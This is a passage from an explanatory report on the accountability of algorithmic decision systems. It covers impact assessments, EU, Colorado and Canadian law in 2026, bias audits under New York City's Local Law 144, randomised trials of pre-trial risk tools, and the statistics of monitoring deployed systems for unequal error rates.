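| People affected | Points for consulting outsiders | No duty to consult them | Engagement is one of the four parts |
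| What follows | The level determines the safeguards | The deployer notifies a regulator | A mitigation plan |

The one real advantage of a score is that safeguards follow from it automatically. A written description can capture a harm that no questionnaire anticipated, but the regulator has to interpret it. Combining the two would probably work best, with fixed safeguards for certain uses and a written description of everything else.

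### Harms that nobody listed

An assessor can rate only the harms that an assessment lists. Canada's immigration department has published an assessment of a model it uses to sort visitor visa applications by risk. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared that assessment and an official peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited effects. Applicants could not tell how the department had reached its decisions, and compared their cases to try to work it out.

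They also described the waiting itself as a harm, because a pending visa can hold up a family's plans or a job. The assessment did not adequately capture this harm. Its questionnaire has a question about how long the effects of a decision last, but people can suffer for months before a decision is made.

The study compares predicted effects with people's accounts, not with measured harm. People who post about their visas may be more frustrated than most applicants, and some of the waiting would have happened without the model. A stronger test would compare each rating in a sample of published assessments with complaints, appeals and outcomes two years later. Canada's published forms would make this possible.

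A language model can help lengthen the list of possible harms. In 2024 Zijie Wang and co-authors tested Farsight, a tool that uses a language model to suggest who might be affected by an AI application and how. In a study of 42 people building such applications, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. Today's models are far more capable and would probably suggest more harms. But the study didn't test whether the harms people identified later occurred, and a longer list takes more work to check.

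### Assessments inside a company

In 2021 a large audio-streaming company introduced common requirements for teams that build algorithms. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues analysed 107 of the resulting assessments and interviewed eight employees for *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (2024). The assessment form had more than two dozen questions. Teams had to describe a realistic worst case, report any measurements of unequal outcomes and explain what was preventing them from running tests.

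The teams found many specific problems. One system made compilations only for artists with a minimum number of tracks, which excluded newcomers. Recommendations could be less relevant in countries where the company had little data, and fraud checks could cut off genuine subscribers. Some of these harms would have been hard for an outsider to guess. The categories from academic research gave teams a starting point but often seemed too vague to act on.

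Teams found it easier to identify a possible harm than to measure it. They said they lacked suitable metrics, baselines for comparison, and thresholds for action. Some had inherited old systems that nobody on the team fully understood. Others depended on data from another team's system and could not persuade that team to fix it. Teams also struggled to justify spending engineers' time on these problems when product work was waiting.

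The assessments still led the company to set up projects that improved recommendations and search, collect better data on its effects, stop using some data it did not need, and add safety mechanisms. Ashar and colleagues do not report how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, or whether the harms that teams predicted occurred. They acknowledge as a limitation that the process did not directly involve artists or listeners who might have been harmed.

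The interviews suggest that employees took assessments more seriously when they had concrete tasks and recognition from managers. Telling them that it was the right thing to do did not always motivate them, particularly when they saw the process as overhead. The researchers also recommend including this work in performance reviews. A company can adopt these measures voluntarily, but it can also drop them when its priorities change.

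### What San José did with its assessment

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to find out whether software could detect cars that had been parked for more than 72 hours. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove around one district, and companies used the images to train their algorithms. The companies tried to detect things such as potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

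The city's privacy office was already working with the research institute Data & Society on an assessment with local community groups. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents feared the city would use the system to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. Residents also asked what the system was for and whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waits for shelter.

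While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story on the pilot that reported many of the same concerns. After a public backlash, the city dropped the detection of tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety.

Young and Kneese conclude that the article did more than the assessment to make the city act, even though their own institute ran the assessment. But residents had named road safety as a priority during the assessment, so it probably influenced what the city did instead. With only one city to study and both influences present at the same time, nobody can tell whether the city would have changed course after receiving the findings if the article had not appeared.

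Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, publish early findings, and hold some sessions in public and others in private for the people most at risk. City staff told them that earlier publication could have answered some of the concerns in the article. They also suggest working with journalists, but warn that this can damage the cooperation assessors rely on to get access to a system.

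Amsterdam had a similar experience, without the front-page coverage. The city consulted its Participation Council, which objected to Smart Check but had no power over the decision. The city carried on until its own pilot failed.

*Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report by Emanuel Moss and co-authors at Data & Society, explains what is missing in such cases. It compares impact assessments in several fields and identifies ten components that together determine whether an assessment holds anyone to account:

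- a source of legitimacy, such as a law
- an actor who must explain itself and a forum that can judge it
- an event that triggers the assessment
- a time frame
- public access to the results
- public consultation
- a method
- assessors
- a definition of the impacts to measure
- a link between those impacts, the harms people suffer and some form of redress.

In San José, the assessors had a method and consulted the public, but no forum could make the city respond until newspaper readers took on that role. Canada's directive has a stronger legal basis, and the government can penalise departments that do not comply. But for a Level I system, the department largely judges itself.

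The last two components matter because an impact is only a measurement used as a proxy for a harm, much as the hospital algorithm used cost as a proxy for health. An assessment can go wrong in the same way if it measures how long a decision takes but not how the delay affects the people waiting.

### The law in late 2026

Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has postponed it. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028. The stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on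 AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had wanted to link the delay to whether organisations had what they needed to comply, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

European data protection law still requires deployers to assess a system when its use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. National regulators can add their own categories of data use that require an assessment. *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act* examines the requirements in 30 European countries and finds them fragmented. Two cities in different countries could therefore have different duties when using the same model.

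Colorado has gone further and dropped its requirement. Its 2024 AI Act would have made deployers of high-risk systems carry out impact assessments, run risk-management programmes and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). The act never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

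The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), repeals and rewrites the whole part of the state code that contained the 2024 act, and the new version does not require impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, developers must instead tell deployers about a system's intended uses, its training data, and its known limitations and harmful uses. Deployers must notify people that they use such a system, keep records for three years and explain unfavourable decisions. People also gain some rights to correction and human review.

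These duties should help people who have already received a bad decision, but they do less to prevent one. A developer has to disclose the limitations it knows about, so one that never looks for problems will have fewer to disclose. The state also expects little enforcement work. The act gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post.

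Canada still requires impact assessments, but outsiders cannot always see the results. The law professor Teresa Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments are meant to publish their assessments and that some are available. In November 2025 the government released a register of its AI systems, but a reader may not learn from it how to challenge one. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined the register in *Bureaucratic Silences* and found 409 systems, 86% of them for internal use. They argue that the entries describe the technology but leave out the staff judgement and uncertainty involved in using it.

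### Too costly or too weak

Critics of mandatory assessments say that they take skilled staff away from other work and delay useful systems. This concern has influenced legislators. The EU's amendments aim to reduce the regulatory burden, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). If each of the streaming company's 107 assessments had taken 40 hours, together they would have taken about two and a half years of one person's work. A company that operates in more than 180 countries can spare that much staff time, but a small charity might struggle to assess even one system. Delay also harms people, such as those waiting for a benefit that a model would have helped them get sooner.

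Supporters of impact assessments can reply that the burden should depend on the stakes, as it does in Canada, and that deployers can reuse earlier work, as Article 27 of the EU AI Act allows. Skipping the assessment can also be expensive if a deployer later has to abandon its model. But Amsterdam assessed its system unusually thoroughly and still lost its investment this way, so an assessment saves money only if someone is willing to stop a project because of it.

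Other critics think assessments are too weak. The organisation that wants the system usually writes the assessment, and often nobody can force it to act on the findings. An assessment may then do harm by making a bad project look responsible.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst offers a partial reply in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He expects companies to shape the process to suit their own interests, but argues that regulators can still learn from the documents how companies build these systems, and use that to write better rules. The Canadian insurance assessment supports his argument, because anyone can read it and find the contradictions. Assessments are useful in this way only if they are public and someone has time to read them. They also do little for people whom a system harms before the rules improve.

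Both criticisms apply to that assessment. Staff spent time filling 20 pages, which identify one way a claimant could lose money but don't estimate how often that would happen. The department could have estimated this from the manual checks it was already planning. Suppose officers recalculate 1,000 randomly chosen claims that the model marked as "no change" and find that 20 of the claimants are owed money. If the model closes 100,000 claims a year, about 2,000 people would lose out, with a likely range of 1,100 to 2,900. A rule could require the department to estimate this number, and either lower or justify it, before the model closes any claims. This would take less writing than the current form and would be harder to ignore.

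## Auditing for bias from outside

No outside expert had to check the Canadian employment department's impact assessment. In a bias audit, someone other than the developer or deployer compares how a system treats different groups. The auditor may be a firm that the deployer hires, a regulator, a journalist, or a researcher working without the deployer's consent. How much auditors can discover depends mostly on their access to the system.

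### Four kinds of access

| What the auditor has | What they can find | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Missing groups and figures that contradict each other | Errors in the records behind the figures |
| Test queries, meaning invented cases that they submit to the system | Whether changing a name or a photograph changes the output | How often real people get a bad result |
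| Outcome records, showing who applied, their group and the decision | Selection rates and impact ratios, plus error rates if the records show what happened later | The cause of a gap |
| The model and its training data | Skewed labels, proxies and less discriminatory alternatives | What staff do with the output |

*Gender Shades* examined face-analysis systems without the companies' help, because the study needed only test queries. ProPublica used outcome records to examine COMPAS. Tracing the hospital algorithm's bias to its label required the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as outcome records.

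Each kind of access leaves an auditor unable to detect some biases. Suppose a hiring model gives applicants lower scores for gaps in employment. An auditor who submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's first name will find nothing wrong, although the model may reject many more mothers than fathers. An auditor with outcome records could find that difference, but one who has the model and no list of applicants cannot calculate a selection rate.

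### Choices that change the result

Two honest auditors with the same records can reach different conclusions because they must choose which groups to compare. Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women from 100 applicants in each group. Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and white applicants. But the tool selects Black women at two-thirds the rate of Black men or white women, an impact ratio of 0.67.

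The auditor also decides which cases to include. Results may differ between last year's applications and this year's, and pooling several jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Applicants can usually decline to give their sex or race, and the hardest choice is often how to handle people whose group wasn't recorded.

Suppose 400 men, 400 women and 200 people who did not give their sex apply to an employer. The tool selects 200 of the men and 180 of the women. If the auditor leaves out the other 200 people, the selection rates are 50% for men and 45% for women. The impact ratio is then 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

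Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a formula for how far the missing people could change a group's selection rate:

a/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x)/(n + x)

Here a is the number of women the tool selected, n is the number of women known to have applied, and x is the number of applicants of unknown sex. The lower limit assumes that all 200 of these applicants were women and the tool rejected them all, which gives 180/600, or 30%. The upper limit assumes that the tool selected all 200 women instead, which gives 380/600, or about 63%. Dividing both limits by the men's rate of 50% shows that the true impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. If just 51 of the unknown applicants were women the tool rejected, and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

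An auditor with outcome records can narrow those extreme limits, because the records show how many of the 200 the tool selected. That number is 80 in the last two rows of this table.

| Assumption about the 200 people | Women's rate | Men's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 45% | 50% | 0.90 |
| All are women, and the tool rejected them all | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 100 are women, all rejected, and the men's rate stays the same | 36% | 50% | 0.72 |
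| 100 women and 100 men, with 40 of each selected | 44% | 48% | 0.92 |
| 100 women and 100 men, with 20 women and 60 men selected | 40% | 52% | 0.77 |

The employer passes in the fourth row and fails in the fifth, although the tool selected the same people in both. A careful auditor would publish the range as well as the 0.90, and might try to narrow the range by contacting a sample of the 200.

### What New York City requires

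The main test of compulsory bias audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that employers and employment agencies use in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three main duties. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

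The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so the Black women in the earlier example would have their own ratio. The audit doesn't cover disability or age. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 30/70, or 0.43.

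The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Under the city's guidance, employers need not act on the result, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

The law relies instead on publicity. Applicants are supposed to avoid employers with bad results, which gives employers and vendors a reason to improve their tools. But an employer generally does not have to offer another way to apply, so an applicant who objects to the tool may have to give up on the job.

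A published ratio could also help someone bring a discrimination claim under another law, though federal law has become harder to rely on for this. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against disparate impact. New York State, however, has amended its own anti-discrimination law to cover disparate impact, so a low ratio may still create a legal risk for an employer there.

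Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same software and have different duties because one says its managers give more weight to interviews.

### What employers published

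In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. An employer whose report wasn't found might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might have posted the report where nobody could find it. It might also have received a bad result and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. This makes the law very hard to evaluate, because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

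An employer may have good financial reasons not to publish an audit. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues point out that a published audit could supply evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more.

Gerchick and colleagues continued the search until November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours on it and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. More than 98% of these companies reportedly use software to track applicants, but some of that software probably falls outside the law, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure violations.

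Wright and colleagues found that 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because an audit reports many ratios. If 4% of ratios fall below 0.8 and the ratios are independent, an audit with 18 ratios has about a 52% chance of containing at least one low ratio. In Gerchick and colleagues' data, every low ratio came from a comparison by race, either alone or combined with sex.

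The missing data are a bigger problem than the low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Where the audits gave enough information, Gerchick and colleagues applied the formula above and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones. Both figures show that many passing ratios are less reliable than they look, though not that the tools discriminate.

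Other audits showed little about how a tool treated real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data if an employer has too few past cases, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. One audit used a computer's random number function to generate applicants' scores, which will average about the same for every group whatever the tool does.

Even when an audit uses real data, it may include few or no applicants to the employer that relies on it, because auditors can pool data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in different employers' audits. They thought the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue probably shared some analyses. The law's pooling rules could explain the overlap, but someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

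### How the city enforced the law

The city assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly handles issues like unpaid wages and misleading sales. Mayuga (2025), who then led the department, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. Mayuga also said that the department had received few complaints and preferred to start with education.

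In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement ineffective. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality and methods of the audits, the auditors' independence and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

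The 17 are possible violations, and one company may account for several, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for the 32 companies. The sample came from lists of companies that had already published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed problems in the documents it read, but it provides no evidence about employers that failed to publish a required audit.

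The small number of complaints is also weak evidence that employers were complying. The department received only two during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). But DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaints line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants are also unlikely to know that the employer used a tool covered by the law.

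The department agreed to carry out 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, track annual audits and ask the city's technology office for help. But it said there was no evidence of widespread violations, and it declined to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found or to find out why so few people complained. It also declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to do this, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's staff concluded it could.

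The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more staff. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) told the council in March about lawsuits and settlements over unpaid wages, false advertising and illegal fees. In May, in testimony with the same title, he added more cases and said the department could now employ up to 561 people, more than ever before. Neither list of cases includes one under Local Law 144.

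New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill from May, summarised in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an AI office inside the department to handle complaints and recommend enforcement.

There are signs that the department plans to do more. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for companies, names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. A penalty for failing to publish an audit would be stronger evidence of change, because it would show that the department could identify an employer that had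 not published one.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, an auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the result. But the employer or its vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor. When Gerchick and colleagues could match a 2024 report with one from 2023, the same auditor had almost always produced both. Rehiring an auditor who already knows the tool is sensible, but the prospect of another contract gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy.

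Auditors often depend on their clients for information too. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's model and training data. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed and worried that the loosely written rules would let less careful firms select favourable data.

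The choice of data can determine whether a tool passes an audit. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, an impact ratio of 0.70. With 100 men and 100 women in each dataset, chance alone will produce a passing ratio of 0.8 or more about one time in five. An auditor who can choose from five such datasets will find at least one that passes about two-thirds of the time. Researchers call this discrimination-hacking. There is no proof that any New York auditor has done it, but it can't be detected from the published result alone.

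One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' study gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The tools may have been good, or employers whose tools failed may have published nothing. Some of those employers may have stopped using the tools, which would be a success for the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided automated tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. The published audits would look much the same whether employers had dropped the worst tools or hidden the results.

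A public register would help separate these explanations. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish the audits in a standard format and keep the old versions. Some employers now replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared before they could save a proper copy. If employers also had to tell the agency when they stopped using a tool, the agency could see whether bad results led to change.

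A public body could also do the auditing. In November 2025 the New York City Council voted 48 to 0 for a bill on the algorithms that city agencies use. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* describes a city office that would assess these tools, take complaints and carry out corrective action. The office would not need to please a paying client, but it would be judging other parts of the same city government.

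The EU's Digital Services Act, as adopted in 2022, keeps private auditors but gives them and outside researchers a stronger position. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. The fee cannot depend on the result, and a firm cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to say what it will change or justify not following a recommendation. Approved researchers can also request internal data from these companies to study serious risks to society.

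New York employers have neither of those last two duties. A duty to respond would force an employer with a ratio of 0.3 to explain why it was still using the tool. Access to outcome records would let researchers check whether that ratio was right and see what happened to applicants whose race or sex was missing.

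## Trialling a system and monitoring it after release

An audit shows how a system has already treated people. A deployer can find problems sooner and harm fewer people by introducing the system in stages and deciding at each stage whether to continue.

### Three stages

The invented city could start with a shadow run, in which the model scores every new application but caseworkers work as before, without seeing the scores. The model flagged 16% of applications in testing, so the city expects about 64 flags from the first 400 live ones. If it gets 100, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the developers should look for a broken data feed or a change in who is applying. They can make this check without knowing which flags were right. But the city cannot learn from a shadow run how caseworkers will react to flags, because they don't see any.

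The next stage is a limited trial with a comparison group. A computer randomly assigns each application to be reviewed by a caseworker with or without the model's flag. The two groups of applicants are then alike on average, so the flags are the likely cause of any difference in results larger than chance would produce. Amsterdam's pilot had no comparison group, according to Lighthouse Reports, so it could not show whether the model was better than the caseworkers.

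A weakness of randomising by application is that caseworkers may learn which details affect the model's output and look for them in their other files, which makes the two groups more alike. The city could randomise whole offices instead, but if it has only six, it will struggle to separate the model's effect from ordinary differences between offices.

If the trial goes well, the city can use the system more widely, under stopping rules it wrote before seeing any results. Writing them early helps because people who have spent years on a project can usually find a reason to continue it. On 5,000 applications a year, the model would flag about 800, and in testing 56% of its flags were wrong. One rule might be to pause the system if more than 130 of the first 200 flags are wrong, which the city could check after three months. The chance of a pause is less than 1% if the model works as well as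 it did in testing, and about 93% if the share of wrong flags has risen to 70%.

The rule should also name the person who pauses the system and the process that replaces it. Otherwise the city may find that nobody feels entitled to stop the system, or that the caseworkers who used to do the job have left.

### Why a trial has to measure outcomes

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate tool achieves nothing if staff ignore it, while a weak one might help by making decisions more consistent. They describe a trial in which some caseworkers received a tool that recommended an employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, by contrast, advisers who used students' data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Nobody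 could have predicted either result from a model's error rate alone.

The Public Safety Assessment, the pre-trial tool that led some courts to detain too many people, has since gone through randomised trials. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results from Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners received the tool's scores and recommendation in a random half of first hearings. The commissioners decided whether to release each defendant on a signature or demand cash bail. The researchers followed each case for two years.

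| | Score available | Score not available |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, among defendants with a risk score of 5 out of 6 | 45% | 58% |
| Bail of $500 or less, same defendants | 30% | 19% |
| Higher bail, same defendants | 25% | 23% |
| New criminal activity, all defendants | 28% | 27% |

The commissioners moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations, but the researchers found no significant change in new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. They tentatively suggest that this was because the scores separated risky defendants from safe ones poorly in Dane County, and because bail itself seemed to make little difference to how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay bail. If that is right, even a much more accurate score could have achieved little.

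Griffin and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect", which is a little too strong. Judging by interim figures, the full trial had about 4,700 cases. With that many, the true effect on new crime could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.5. The trial rules out a large improvement, but not a small benefit or a small harm.

### Learning from outcomes that nobody sees

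A trial also helps with selective labels, the problem that a court never learns what people would have done under a decision it didn't make. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that randomising who sees the score lets researchers compare the error rates of decisions made with and without it, even though neither rate is known.

Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom T would behave well if released on a signature. Nobody knows T, but randomisation makes it about the same in both halves. The court can count how many people it released and how many of them behaved well.

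| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved well | 600 | 620 |
| Released and misbehaved | 150 | 145 |
| Had to pay bail but would have behaved well | T − 600 | T − 620 |
| Total errors | T − 450 | T − 475 |

Subtracting one total from the other removes T. The score has prevented 25 errors per 1,000 defendants, whatever T is.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 early cases from Dane County and found no significant improvement from giving commissioners the score. They also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The trial didn't test this, so they could calculate only a range, but every value in it meant more unnecessary demands for bail. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioners. Researchers could use the same records to check a newer model before any court tried it.

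*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a second trial of the same tool, in four Utah counties. The judges decided these cases from paper files, without a hearing. In Dane County the tool's recommendations had usually been harsher than the commissioners' decisions, but the Utah judges were much harsher than the tool recommended. They released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the score, and 24% when they did.

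Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks bail is. A risk score estimates only how likely a person is to misbehave if released without bail. Among people with the same score, bail might deter one, have no effect on another and even make a third more likely to offend. Imai and colleagues therefore tried different weights for new crimes, for bail itself and for bail that turned out to be unnecessary. The more heavily they weighted bail, the more often decisions made with the score were better than those made without it. With other weights, the result was unclear or judges did better without the score.

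*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a similar trade-off in Virginia, where a simulation suggested that following an algorithm's recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. The legislature had introduced the tool mainly to imprison fewer low-risk people, so by the legislature's standard this might count as success. A city should likewise decide how bad a wrongful investigation is compared with a missed case before it sees its trial results. The Utah findings also suggest that the city should run its own trial if it can, since the same tool can push decisions in opposite directions in two places.

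### What to watch after release

Once a system is in general use, the deployer needs several kinds of information, because the signs of trouble that appear first are the hardest to interpret.

| What the city watches | When it knows | What this can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The same day | Missing data, or a change in who applies | Whether decisions are still right |
| Scores and flags by group | The same day | A sudden rise in flags, or a new gap between groups | Whether the flags are right |
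| Overrides | Within days | Staff who ignore the model, or never question it | Who was right |
| Error rates by group | Weeks to years later | Wrongful flags and missed cases | Small differences, and people nobody checked |
| Complaints | Weeks later | Harms that nobody listed | People who don't know that the system exists |

Epic's sepsis tool shows why a hospital should monitor more than one measure. According to Liu and colleagues, the tool raised an alert for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. A hospital could have counted the alerts on the first day and guessed that nurses would soon tire of them, but someone had to review patients' records to find the missed cases.

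A caseworker who overrides the model by dismissing a flag may have made a sensible decision even if the application later turns out to have needed investigating. Liu and colleagues warn against judging such choices by hindsight, so the city should look at many overrides together. Experts could re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags. If they find that 56% were wrong, the same share as among all flags, the caseworkers did no better than if they had dismissed flags at random. If they find that 80% were wrong, the caseworkers are noticing something that the model misses.

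New York City's child protection agency has had several of these problems. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes a model that ranks about 50,000 investigations a year so that a quality team can review the 3,000 with the highest scores. The agency retrained the model in 2025 because changes in policy and practice had altered the data. The model predicts whether the agency will confirm an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. An error rate calculated today therefore describes predictions made two years ago.

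The reviews may also prevent some of the abuse, which would make correct predictions look wrong. The standard remedy is to skip the review for a few high-scoring cases chosen at random, but few people would accept that for children who may be in danger. The agency could instead compare children just above the cut-off for review with those just below it, since the two groups should be very similar. Liu and colleagues discuss this method, known as regression discontinuity. It works only if the scores determine who gets a review, and it provides little evidence about the children at greatest risk.

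### Why small groups wait longest

Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of one group and 12% of another. The number of cases the city needs from each group to detect the gap is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the city an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists. The city would need about 3,840 cases per group. At 30 cases a month, collecting that many from one group would take more than ten years, and the city will probably have replaced the model by then.

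| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed per group | Time at 30 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 10.7 years |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1.9 years |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 6.5 months |
| 10% and 30% | 60 | 2 months |

More data on the larger group doesn't help much. Even with unlimited cases from the group with the 10% rate, the city would need about 2,070 cases from the other group, which would take almost six years to collect. The city can only use cases where it knows the correct answer, so to measure false positive rates it also has to check some applications that the model did not flag.

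Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely, just as testing many subgroups does. If the model treats both groups equally and the city tests each month's cases separately at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The city needs to choose the significance level and the schedule before it starts testing, for the same reason that it needs a stopping rule.

Pooling data across cities can shorten the wait. Twenty cities using the same model, each with 30 cases a month from the smaller group, could together detect the two-point gap in about six and a half months. Pooled figures can hide a problem in one city, just as they did for individual jobs in the hiring study, so each city would still have to check its own results.

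Most monitoring assumes that a system is fair until someone proves otherwise, which may never be possible when a group is small. The city could instead keep the system on a limited scale until there is evidence that the gap in error rates is smaller than, say, five percentage points. If both error rates are really 10%, about 445 cases from each group would usually be enough, which would take 15 months to collect. The deployer would then bear the burden of uncertainty instead of the smaller group, which seems the better default when a wrong flag can leave someone without money for rent.

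### Who sees the data, who can stop the system and who pays

Several proposals would make this kind of checking routine. They differ most in who has the power to act on what it finds.

| Proposal | Who sees the data | Who can stop the system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU monitoring and incident reports | The developer, and regulators for serious incidents | Developer, deployer or regulator | Mainly the developer |
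| US change plans for medical AI | The manufacturer, while the regulator sees the plan | Manufacturer or regulator | The manufacturer |
| Algorithmovigilance | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital |
| Aggregated individual reporting | Whoever collects the reports | Developer or deployer, unless a regulator runs the scheme | Whoever collects the reports |
| Incident databases | Everyone | Nobody | Charities and international bodies |
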